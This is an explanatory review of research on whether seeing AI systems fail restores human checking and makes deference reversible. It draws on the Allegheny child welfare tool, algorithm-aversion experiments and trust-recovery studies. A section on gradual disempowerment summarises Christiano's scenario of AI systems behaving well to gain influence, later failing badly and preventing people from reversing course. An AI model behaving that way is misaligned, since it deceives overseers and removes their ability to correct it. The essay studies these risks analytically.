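# Do visible AI failures restore human scrutiny and make deference to AI reversible?

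## What would have to happen for a failure to undo deference?

Deference to artificial intelligence (AI) means acting on an AI system's judgement instead of one's own, without an independent check. A doctor who signs off a machine's reading of a scan without looking at the scan defers to it, and so does a lawyer who files a chatbot's citations without looking them up. People disagree about whether seeing an AI system fail undoes this habit. Some think it does, because people quickly lose trust in machines they see fail and go back to judging for themselves. Others think the loss of trust is brief, seldom leads to checking, and comes too late, when people no longer notice errors and those who could have caught them have lost the skill.

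Call workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to screen in a report of neglect or abuse for investigation or screen it out. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the two models behind the score. One estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and the other estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score from either model for any child in the report. If any child's placement score reaches 18, the report is labeled "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

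A worker there might stop opening the records behind the score, and send high-scoring cases to an investigator and close low-scoring ones. She would be deferring to the score whether or not it is any good.

### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

Trust is the belief that a system will perform well, and researchers measure it by asking people. Reliance is how much people use or follow a system, which researchers measure by observing behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the same distinction between a subjective attitude and observable behaviour. Scrutiny is checking an output against something else before acting on it. Trust, reliance and scrutiny often change together, but one can change without the others.

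Suppose the worker hears that the tool has misjudged several families and trusts it less. Calls are still waiting, and for some reports the software has already filled in a decision. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains that high-risk and low-risk labels set a default, and that supervisors may override it and "do so regularly". If she leaves the default alone, her reliance has not changed. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of invented facts and weak mathematics but kept using AI, one of them because nothing else was available at two in the morning. These interviews show that low trust and high reliance can coexist, but not how often they do.

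Reliance can also fall without a loss of trust. The worker may think the score is accurate and still close a high-scoring report because a colleague visited the family last week. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the score in their setting covers one consideration among several, so a worker who departs from it has not necessarily stopped trusting it.

Scrutiny can change while the other two stay the same. If the worker gets an extra half hour per report, she may read the records, find that the score was usually right, and accept it as often as before, even though she no longer defers to it. She may also scrutinize the score less because it matches her hunch; *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreement with an AI's conclusion reduced scrutiny of its reasoning. Or she might stop using the score and guess. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) warns of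 a similar outcome, in which lower trust may lead people to avoid a system entirely without improving their decisions about when to rely on it.

This makes acceptance rates hard to interpret. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to score the risk that a victim of domestic violence will suffer further abuse. Officers can raise the score, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*. Critics in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* take the figure to mean that police are abdicating the decision. A chief inspector in the same article considers the calculation usually adequate. Officers who checked every case and agreed with nearly all of the scores would produce the same 95%, so the figure measures how much police rely on the program but not how much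 of that reliance is deference.

A fault in the Allegheny tool gives better evidence about scrutiny. For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen displayed scores that differed, mostly by a little, from those the model should have produced. Workers did not simply follow the screen, since they treated reports with similar displayed scores differently. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated, but about 30% of the rest. They screened in 66% of all reports with a mandatory label, but 57% of those given the label only because of the fault. Outside the highest band, workers corrected overstated risk much less clearly than understated risk.

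The records are retrospective, and the "correct" score is only an estimate. Still, the workers evidently considered more than the score they were shown. They largely avoided automation bias, which is following wrong advice from an automated system when one could have rejected it. They seem to have done so without knowing that the tool was broken, so people do not always need to see a failure before they scrutinize a tool's advice.

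### The six steps

According to the self-correction argument, a failure will lead people who are not already checking AI output to start checking it.

1. **Somebody notices the failure.** If the worker closes a report because its score was wrongly low, no investigator visits, and the mistake may surface only if the child comes to harm. The share of a system's errors that somebody notices is its detection rate.
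2. **People blame the system.** The worker made the decision, and an inquiry may find that she misjudged the case. Misattribution, blaming a person for an error that the system made, leaves the system's reputation intact.
3. **Trust falls.** Psychologists have a name for one strong form of this reaction, algorithm aversion: choosing a human judge over an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err.
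4. **Checking rises.** The worker opens the records. Unease alone does not count, and neither does ignoring the score and guessing.
5. **The change lasts.** It has to survive months of good scores and long queues, and so has to withstand automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it has been reliable.
6. **People can still judge the case or do the work.** Deskilling, losing the ability to do or judge a task because a system has been doing it, would leave the worker looking at records that she can no longer interpret.

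A salient failure is an error that people notice, understand as an error and remember. In forecasting, people may notice a bad outcome without it becoming a salient failure. Of the reports that Allegheny workers screened in after the tool arrived, 56% did not lead the agency to open a case or connect the family to an existing one. A worker may reasonably be untroubled when an investigator finds nothing to act on, since this is common and, as De-Arteaga and colleagues observe, any predictor of human behaviour, human or machine, is bound to make mistakes.

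A failure undoes deference only if all six steps happen. If people notice an error but blame the worker, they trust the tool as much as before. They may also lose trust in the tool but regain it by the following month, leaving the old routine in place. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. All six would then happen about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). With a 90% chance for each step, they would happen about 53% of the time.

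Systems fail more than once, which gives self-correction more chances to work. With a 26% chance of full recovery each time, ten independent failures would give about a 95% chance of at least one. But that figure depends on the failures being independent. Publicity may vary from one failure to the next, but recovery depends on the same workforce each time. If that workforce can no longer judge cases unaided, the sixth step will be as blocked after the tenth failure as it was after the first.

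A rule could also restore scrutiny without anyone losing trust in the tool. A county could require a second reader for every closed report, and even staff who admire the tool would have to comply. This would still depend on someone first seeing a reason for the rule, the county continuing to fund it in later budgets, and second readers understanding the reports.

### Attitude, habit and capacity

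Reversing deference can mean changing an attitude, changing a habit or regaining a capacity. The worker's attitude changes when she stops trusting the score. Her habit changes when she routinely opens the records again, even on days when nothing has reminded her of the failure. Capacity returns when she, or the office as a whole, can again make a competent decision without the score. Deference is fully reversible only if people can withdraw it and replace it with competent judgement of their own.

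The attitude, the habit and the capacity each need different evidence. A questionnaire can measure the attitude the day after a scandal. The habit can be seen only in records of behaviour over time. To test the capacity, researchers have to take the system away, or give people wrong outputs, and see how well they do.

Chat logs give some reason to distinguish a single act of checking from a habit. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified 368,644 replies to checkable answers from AI chatbots and found that users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. Their category includes asking the same chatbot "Are you sure?", which would not count as scrutiny in the stricter sense above, and their logs miss any checking that users did elsewhere. After one such reply, another was 25.5 percentage points more likely at the next opportunity, but most of that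 difference came from differences between conversations. Within a single conversation, the association was slightly negative overall and reached only about 3 to 4 points in the longer ones. This suggests that users who challenge an answer are mostly sceptical throughout the conversation, and that one challenge only weakly causes the next. The study did not follow people after a salient failure, so it cannot show whether such a failure would form a habit of checking.

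Workers' capacity to overrule a tool depends on their access to information as well as their skills. The Allegheny workers could still open the county's data system, where the records remained correct despite the fault, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after the tool was introduced would do as well. If a county trained new staff only on the score, or closed their access to the records, it could still involve a human in every decision but have nobody able to overrule the tool for good reasons.

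### Why reversibility matters

How much this matters beyond one hotline depends partly on the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that humanity could lose its influence without any AI system seizing power. The paper contends that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. On this account, if AI takes over the work, these systems will no longer need people, and people will also be less able to steer them.

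Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and that this feedback is much weaker when the money comes from taxes on AI profits. They compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue and answer less to their people. They also do not expect the usual correctives to make up for one another's failures. If a government redistributes AI wealth to replace lost wages, citizens come to depend on it just as it stops depending on them. Growth may be rapid and public services efficient, so citizens could lose influence without any obvious failure.

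"Gradual Disempowerment" concludes that the gradual loss of human influence to AI could "subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction" and become "effectively irreversible". The paper says intervention is currently possible, and proposes measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and strengthening democratic processes. But it also says that limits on AI's role would probably serve mostly as stopgaps, and that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

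Deference to AI would rise as people lost control of it, for instance when politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. How strongly a rise in deference indicates lost control depends on whether people can reverse it. If people reliably return to using their own competent judgement after failures, a high acceptance rate is weaker evidence of lost control, because it may show only that a system has been working well lately. The same rate is stronger evidence if people keep deferring through failures, or if they stop deferring but find that they cannot do the job themselves.

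Kulveit and colleagues rest much of their case on competition. They argue that a firm that keeps strict human oversight may lose to a rival that does not. Such a firm could distrust its AI, remember every failure, and have competent staff, but still feel that it has to defer. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that firms and individuals will stop investing in human skills once they expect machines to take over the work, so human capacity could start to shrink before the machines arrive.

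Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) partly supports both sides. He imagined AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes in place of less crime. He wrote that "for a while" people would cope by recognising the problems, improving the measures and imposing ad hoc restrictions, which is close to what the self-correction view predicts. But he expected these fixes to stop working as the systems grew too complex for human reasoning to repair, perhaps without everyone ever agreeing at any one moment that things had gone wrong.

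In the second half of his essay, Christiano worries that some AI systems might behave well because good behaviour wins them influence, and that now and then one would fail badly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs. Mitigation would be expensive, so society might not respond until it had a clear warning. But if people were good at fixing small failures, they might never get a medium-sized one, and reliance would keep growing until many systems failed together and recovery was impossible. People can patch a system without deferring to it less, and successful patches can leave them with no occasion to reduce their deference. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he described the extreme of such a process, when people have delegated work to so many AI systems that they have no other options and the systems could stop them from reversing course.

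Someone who expects failures to correct deference can accept this mechanism but argue that failures are happening early enough to interrupt it. Institutions still employ people who learned the work without AI, as the Allegheny hotline did, and each failure teaches those people where a system is weak. On this view, small errors help prevent serious ones. The pessimist answers that developers use these lessons to improve the next version more often than users learn from them. Users then have better grounds for trusting the system and less practice at working without it.

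## How sharply do people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err?

The self-correction view holds only if people lose trust in a machine when they see it fail, and rely on it less as a result. Much of the evidence that they do goes back to five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), in which people were willing to use an algorithm until they saw it make a mistake. Dietvorst recalled in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that the researchers had expected people to dislike algorithms at first and warm to them after seeing how well they forecast.

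The researchers used "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting. The algorithms they tested were statistical models that produced a single number, so the experiments don't directly show how people react to a chatbot that invents a fact. They test a simple case, in which people see an algorithm make a wrong forecast and then decide whether to bet money on it.

### The five experiments

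In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory played the role of MBA admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each real applicant, including test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted the applicant's percentile among classmates on a measure of success. The measure combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years after graduation. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

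The researchers randomly assigned people to four conditions. The control group saw no forecasts. People in the "human" condition made 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each one. People in the "model" condition saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the right answers. People in the "model-and-human" condition made their own forecasts and saw the model's as well. Before starting on ten more applicants, everyone had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

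The other four studies changed one or more parts of this design.

| Study | People | Task | Bonus for accuracy | Rival to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA success | $1 for each of 10 forecasts within 5 percentiles | Oneself |
| 2 | 206 | MBA success | One of three rules, up to $10 | Oneself |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | Up to $1 for one forecast | Oneself |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | Up to $1 for one forecast | Oneself |
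| 4 | 354 | MBA success | $1 for each of 10 forecasts within 5 percentiles | Another participant |

In the airline task, online workers predicted a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing passengers. They had five facts about the state, such as its population rank and number of major airports, and saw or made ten practice forecasts. A forecast earned $1 minus 15 cents for each rank of error. Study 3b repeated Study 3a with more people because some similar studies before 3a had given weaker results. Study 4 matched each person to a participant from Study 1, showed them what the earlier participant had seen, and had them choose between that participant's forecasts and the model's.

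The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in all five studies. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error on the MBA task and 90–97% more on the airline task, so anyone who wanted the larger bonus should have picked the model.

Two data-analysis tutorials, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give counts from the original data of the people in Studies 1 and 3b who turned away from an algorithm after seeing it err.

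| What people had seen before choosing | Chose the model, Study 1 | Chose the model, Study 3b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own forecasts | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's forecasts | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

In *Algorithm Aversion*, seeing the model perform reduced the share of people who bet on it from 64% to 24% in Study 1 and from 57% to 43% in Study 3b. Seeing their own mistakes had no detectable effect on people's choices in either study. Studies 3a and 4 also found significant drops after people saw the model perform. These results support the claim that people react to a machine's errors, but the size of the reaction varies a great deal.

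The smaller drop is better supported. *Replication report resources*, a teaching page, reports effects similar in size to Study 3b's in Study 3a and in Jung and Seiter's 2021 repeat of 3b, which it describes as the paper's only published replication. The 40-point drop comes from Study 1 alone. The gap could have several causes, since the studies differed in their tasks, participants and stakes. One possible cause is how wrong the model looked, as it missed by about 23 places out of 100 on the MBA task but by only 4 out of 50 on the airline task.

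Everyone in Study 2 was in the model-and-human condition, so the study could not measure a drop in use of the model. It varied the pay rule. People who earned money for getting within 20 percentiles of the truth chose the model less often than people who had to be more precise. They were no less confident in the model, but they were more confident in themselves. How readily people drop an algorithm thus depends partly on whether they think they can do the job without it.

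### How far did trust fall?

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model. The averages were 3.75 and 3.34 in Study 3b, and 3.30 and 2.86 in Study 4. In Study 3a they were nearly the same, at 3.40 and 3.34. Seeing a human's forecasts significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested this, although the human made larger errors.

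When people must choose between a model and a human forecaster, a small fall in trust can produce a large fall in reliance. In Study 1, a loss of half a point on a five-point confidence scale came with a large change in behaviour because it erased the model's lead. The control group had more confidence in the model (3.04) than in themselves (2.70), while people who had watched the model perform rated the two about level, at 2.49 and 2.60. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

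The researchers asked about confidence after people had placed their bets, which makes it harder to say that lower trust caused the change. Some people may have rated the model lower to justify a choice they had already made. Confidence also did not explain the whole effect, because among people who gave similar ratings, those who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose it.

Part of the lost trust was a justified correction of expectations that had been too high. In Study 1, the control group guessed that the model would come within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, and people who had watched it guessed 28%. The model's average bonus of $1.78 out of a possible $10 implies a true figure of about 18%. In Study 3b, the model ranked six of the 50 states perfectly. The control group had expected 30, and people who had watched the model had expected 15.

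People became more realistic about themselves, too. The control group in Study 3b expected to rank about 17 states perfectly, while people in the other three conditions expected to get 8 or 9. People actually managed about two. The experience roughly halved what people expected of both forecasters, which seems to conflict with the idea that they learn only from a machine's mistakes. The bets that followed do look mistaken, because people who had watched the model still expected it, on average, to make more perfect forecasts than they would, yet most of them bet on themselves.

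### What did people see?

Participants in these experiments saw ordinary errors rather than scandals. For example, a model put an applicant at the 60th percentile when the truth was the 83rd. Some of that error is unavoidable. Dietvorst said in the Knowledge at Wharton interview that even the best possible forecast will often be wrong, because so much of the outcome depends on chance.

If people will drop a model over near misses, their deference may correct itself without a disaster. But none of the five studies tested how people react to a salient failure. An obvious mistake might damage trust more than a forecast that was 23 percentiles off, because it would more directly contradict participants' belief that the model was better than they were at avoiding such mistakes.

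The researchers also did not separate the effect of seeing errors from the effect of seeing any performance at all. No group watched a flawless model or a run of the model's best forecasts. The researchers reasoned, correctly, that anyone who watches a real forecaster will see it err. But people who watched the model also saw how well it performed, so they could no longer imagine that it was better than it was. The control group had only the researchers' description of a sophisticated model built by "thoughtful analysts".

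Spending time on the task and discovering how hard it was does not explain why people turned away from the model, because people in the human condition did both and still chose the model as often as the control group did. Something about seeing the model's own forecasts mattered. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that its errors were the problem, citing an anecdote about one success, with no comparison group. The forecaster Nate Silver's model called all 50 states correctly in the 2012 US presidential election and won wide praise.

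More surprisingly, the paper claims that people abandon a model even after seeing it outperform them. Of the 741 people in the five studies who watched both forecasters, 83% saw the model make smaller errors on average. In Study 1, though, the model's advantage was only about 3.5 percentiles and people received feedback on one applicant at a time, so some may not have noticed which forecaster was more accurate.

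The airline task is a better test, since the model made about half as much error as the people did. In Study 3a, 92 of the 99 people who watched both forecasters saw the model win. The full 99 chose the model significantly less often than people who had never watched it (p = 0.030), but the difference was not significant for the 92 alone (p = 0.111, above the usual 0.05 threshold). Since excluding just seven people changed the result, the study was probably too small to be conclusive. In Study 3b, 230 people saw the model win, and the effect among them was clear (p = 0.002). The evidence still supports the claim, though the weaker result in 3a is a reason not to overstate it.

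### Dropping a model is not checking it

Participants could only keep the model or drop it, and neither choice counts as scrutiny. They could not look up an applicant's file, ask for a second opinion, or accept the model's forecast only where it agreed with other evidence. People who dropped the model stopped deferring to it, and their forecasts got worse. Choosing their own forecasts over the model's cost them an average of 40 cents in Study 1 and about 20 cents out of a possible dollar in Study 3b.

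The experiments also made it unusually easy to stop deferring. Participants in Study 1 had to make their own ten forecasts whichever option they chose, so choosing the model saved them no work. Dropping a tool is harder for a hotline worker with calls waiting, or a student with nobody else to ask late at night, so the same loss of trust may change their behaviour much less.

The researchers also did the first two steps of self-correction for their participants, noticing errors and attributing them to the model. They showed the right answer next to each forecast and labelled the forecasts as the model's. Child welfare workers seldom get this kind of feedback.

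Another limit is that the laboratory studies took about 20 minutes, so they measured people's first reaction but not how long it lasts. Massey acknowledged in the Knowledge at Wharton interview that he did not know what would happen to someone who used a driving app for three or four months.

### Why might people forgive a human sooner?

In Studies 2 to 4, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model's abilities with those of its human rival. Participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, but that the human was better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this has reason to expect more errors from a machine that has erred, but improvement from a person. Massey called the belief about human learning a "bad assumption", since human forecasters will often go on making worse mistakes than the algorithm.

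Massey himself once distrusted a model he helped run, which ranked American football teams. After Texas had a shaky start to the season, the model predicted that it would do better against Oklahoma than the betting market expected. Massey refused to publish the pick because he thought the model had never been so wrong, but Texas won. He thought people might be especially unwilling to trust an algorithm when the stakes are high, but at the time he had only indirect evidence.

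The researchers suggested that convincing people that models can learn might reduce the aversion. If so, a company that responds to a failure by promising an improved version could weaken the reaction that the self-correction view depends on. That would be reasonable if the new version were better, but people would keep relying on the system whether or not anyone had checked the improvement.

In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo doubted that "aversion" is the right word, noting that someone can prefer Thai food to Indian food without having an aversion to Indian food. She also suggested that people may think they have information that the model lacks, such as what sort of person picks a particular degree. On that reading, people are choosing the method they think is better, perhaps wrongly, and their choice need not show any special hostility to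 machines.

Dietvorst later explored a different explanation with Soaham Bharti. Their research, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, suggests that people are gambling on exceptional accuracy by choosing human forecasts, which vary more and so are more likely to be either very good or very bad. The 2015 data fit this explanation only in part. In Study 3b, people in every condition thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Even among those who expected more perfect predictions from the model than from themselves, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

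The effect of a visible error depends on why people turn away from the algorithm. If they dislike machines that err, each error should push them back towards human judgement. But people who want the best available forecast will return to the machine as soon as they think it offers one.

### People often start out preferring the algorithm

In both studies with published counts, more than half of the people who had never seen the model perform chose it over themselves. Logg and colleagues (2019), whose abstract appears in the course notes *Algorithm aversion*, found a similar starting point. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for estimates about a picture and for forecasts of which songs would be popular and who would be attracted to whom. Other researchers who were asked to predict the result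 predicted the opposite. Logg and colleagues called the effect "algorithm appreciation".

The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues varied the supposed source of the advice, while Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether people had watched the source make forecasts. Someone can favour algorithms by default and still stop using one after seeing it err. The preference that Logg and colleagues found also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. The 2015 studies show a similar pattern. People bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts (Study 4) than when it was their own (Study 1), though a comparison across separate experiments is only suggestive.

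A recent experiment gives further reason to doubt that people are generally biased against machines. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people online to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Antoniou had registered the plan for the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to select a convenient result afterwards. Like Logg's, the experiment tested reactions to a label, so it is evidence about people's initial willingness to defer, not about what they do after a failure.

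Logg and colleagues found that professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy. If the same holds elsewhere, trained staff are the most likely to stop relying on a system after it errs, but they may also reject its advice when it is right. An institution that wants its staff to overrule a tool for good reasons needs them to recognize when the tool is wrong.

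### A small adjustment can keep people using a flawed model

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for ways to keep people using an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. They asked participants to predict high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told everyone that the statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts.

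In the first study, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts entirely. The second study, with 816 people, also tested smaller adjustments. Of those who could change nothing, 47% chose the model, compared with 68% of those who could adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles and 71% under both the 5-percentile and 10-percentile limits.

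An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do very little to a forecast that misses by 17.5 on average. People seem to have wanted some say in the result without caring much how large it was. Those who could adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles changed them by only 1.33 on average.

The first two studies told people about the model's errors but did not show them any. The third, with 818 people, came closer to a real experience of failure. Participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, then learned their average error and their earnings. When they chose a method for the next ten forecasts, more than 80% in every condition kept using the model in some form, and only 11–19% went back to relying on their own judgement alone. However, participants saw their average error rather than each individual miss. The study also had no group that went without feedback, so it cannot show how much the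 feedback reduced reliance on the model.

In the abstract of an earlier draft of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues claimed that the freedom to modify an algorithm made people "more tolerant of errors". The later version's abstract does not include this claim. They explain in a footnote that they could not interpret the ratings people gave after feedback, because by then participants had also read about two other forecasting methods. The evidence that people keep using an adjustable model is therefore stronger than the evidence that its errors bother them less.

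The adjustments did not improve the forecasts. In the first round of the third study, where the researchers assigned the methods at random, people who could freely change the model's forecasts made significantly larger errors than those who had to accept them. Participants could have checked the model's number against the student's details, which they had in front of them, but if they did, it did not help. The authors warn that the result could differ where people have important information that the model lacks, as the Allegheny hotline workers did.

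The follow-up also complicates the claim that people are harder on machines. In an additional experiment, some participants could use an algorithm's forecasts and others could use a previous participant's. Both groups were told that the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they could not adjust the forecasts, 46% chose the algorithm over their own judgement, but only 21% chose the other person. When they could adjust the forecasts slightly, the shares rose to 69% and 41%. Hearing about an average error may trouble people less than watching the errors happen. If so, a published accuracy figure would be a weak substitute for a visible failure.

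Dietvorst and colleagues wanted people to use better forecasts, and letting them adjust the model served that aim. But in an institution, the same freedom to adjust would also help to keep people using a model they should no longer trust. In the third study, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round chose to use it without adjustments in the second, compared with 12% of those who had not. The researchers note that those who had not been able to adjust the model had received no feedback on their own forecasting, which may explain some of the difference.

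## Does the lost trust come back, and how soon?

Dietvorst and colleagues studied people just after they had seen an algorithm err. To find out whether trust returns, researchers have to keep measuring it while people go on using the system.

In his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) studied how faults affected trust in a simulated pasteurization plant. Operators could run the plant by hand or leave parts of it to three automatic controllers, and they rated their trust as faults came and went. A fault's effect on trust was spread over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. In a second experiment, operators' trust, confidence in their own manual control and individual biases together explained 61–87% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. Reliance in this plant therefore followed trust fairly closely,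 after accounting for operators' confidence in their manual control.

This line of work warrants some caution. Lee et al. (2021) tried to replicate a related plant experiment that Muir and Moray published in 1996, but the results did not match the original patterns. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of replications, classes the attempt as failed.

### How long the damage lasts

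*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game of 60 rounds. In each round, participants saw a question with a fictional premise, a simulated AI's answer and the AI's stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the truth. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence helped predict when it was right. But for one group, it gave five wrong answers in a row after round 10, each with at least 70% confidence.

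Those participants then bet about 5 cents a round, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw the confident errors. The AI behaved normally for 45 rounds after the errors, giving about 31 right answers, but the difference in bets remained. The researchers also varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Correct judgements after round 40 |
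|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

The fall in bets after a single confident error was small and not statistically significant. Five errors lowered bets lastingly, but seven or nine did not lower them any further. By the last 20 rounds, people who had seen five errors were almost as good as the control group at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but they still bet less.

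Their distrust also spread across subjects. When the game mixed trivia with mathematics and the AI made confident errors in only one, bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions in that subject and by 0.53 cents on questions in the other.

The bets are an imperfect measure of trust. Participants could bet that the AI was right or that it was wrong, so a small bet shows that someone was unsure of their own verdict, which is not quite the same as distrusting the AI. The average session also lasted less than seven minutes, and Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might be weaker for people who use a system in bursts, with days in between.

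A single error can have a longer-lasting effect on what people say about a system. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. Trust dropped immediately, then recovered logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly. Participants' ratings of each answer's reliability recovered much faster than their trust in the model. Some participants still expressed distrust after the run of accurate answers.

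*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) found a faster recovery. In its experiment, 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Trust fell significantly after an error but soon returned, and reliance recovered too. Recovery may have been slower in the trivia experiment because a wrong trivia answer is plainly wrong, while people may think a competent adviser could misjudge a legal case. Neither experiment tested that explanation.

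Trust in an AI seems to both rise and fall during ordinary use. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people's trust in an AI rose over time as they watched it perform well, but dipped in the next task whenever they had followed it and it had done worse than they would have. These analyses were exploratory, so they suggest this pattern but don't establish it.

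All of these people learned, or could see for themselves, when the AI was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied whether people found out. In most of their experiments, people answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a model that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. When they did not learn the right answers, they followed the model that was always right 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48% of the time.

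Reliance in these experiments started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. A new employee who never saw the failure is therefore likely to start with high reliance. As such employees join, trust can return across an institution even if the people who saw the failure never regain theirs.

### Do early errors cost more than late ones?

Kahr and colleagues found that early errors damaged trust more than late ones. Trust fell after both, but only early errors significantly reduced reliance. The researchers suggest that a record of good performance makes people more tolerant of an occasional mistake. This is what one would expect if people judge each new outcome together with the ones before it.

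Antino Kim reached a similar conclusion, according to Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a project summary that gives no figures.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, seem to contradict this. They asked 364 people to play military operators or social media moderators and watch an AI classify 14 images. Most participants saw it wrongly flag one harmless image as dangerous. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when the error was severe and came on the last image. When a mild error came on the last image, trust was 3.35. The late, severe error significantly reduced trust only in the military setting.

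Freel and colleagues measured trust only once, after the last image. By then, participants who saw the error on the first image had seen 13 correct classifications since, while those who saw it on the last image had seen none. The experiment therefore can't separate how far trust fell from how much time it had to recover. Its results are compatible with those of Kahr and colleagues if early errors reduce trust more at first but leave more time for it to recover.

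If a good record protects trust in a system, people will react least to its errors after long successful use, when they are also likely to depend on it most. A severe enough error may still lower their trust, as the military result suggests.

### What do apologies and updates repair?

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and, in a second task, counted them. In the delivery task, average trust was 65.3 out of 100 after participants had read a short description of the robot. It rose to 76.5 when the robot succeeded, then fell to 57.0 when it failed. After the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 8.6 of the 19.5 points lost, or 44%. In the counting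 task, the apology recovered 38% of the lost trust.

Some trust returned even though the robot had done nothing in the meantime to show that it would succeed next time. Most of the recovery was in how warm the robot seemed. Participants again rated it as friendly, supportive and communicative, with scores in the high 70s after the delivery task. Their ratings of its competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s.

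The study had only 30 participants, 23 of them men. Every participant received the apology, so some of the recovery might have appeared in the second rating of the robot even without it. The gain faded quickly among the 12 youngest participants, but a group that small provides only weak evidence of an age difference.

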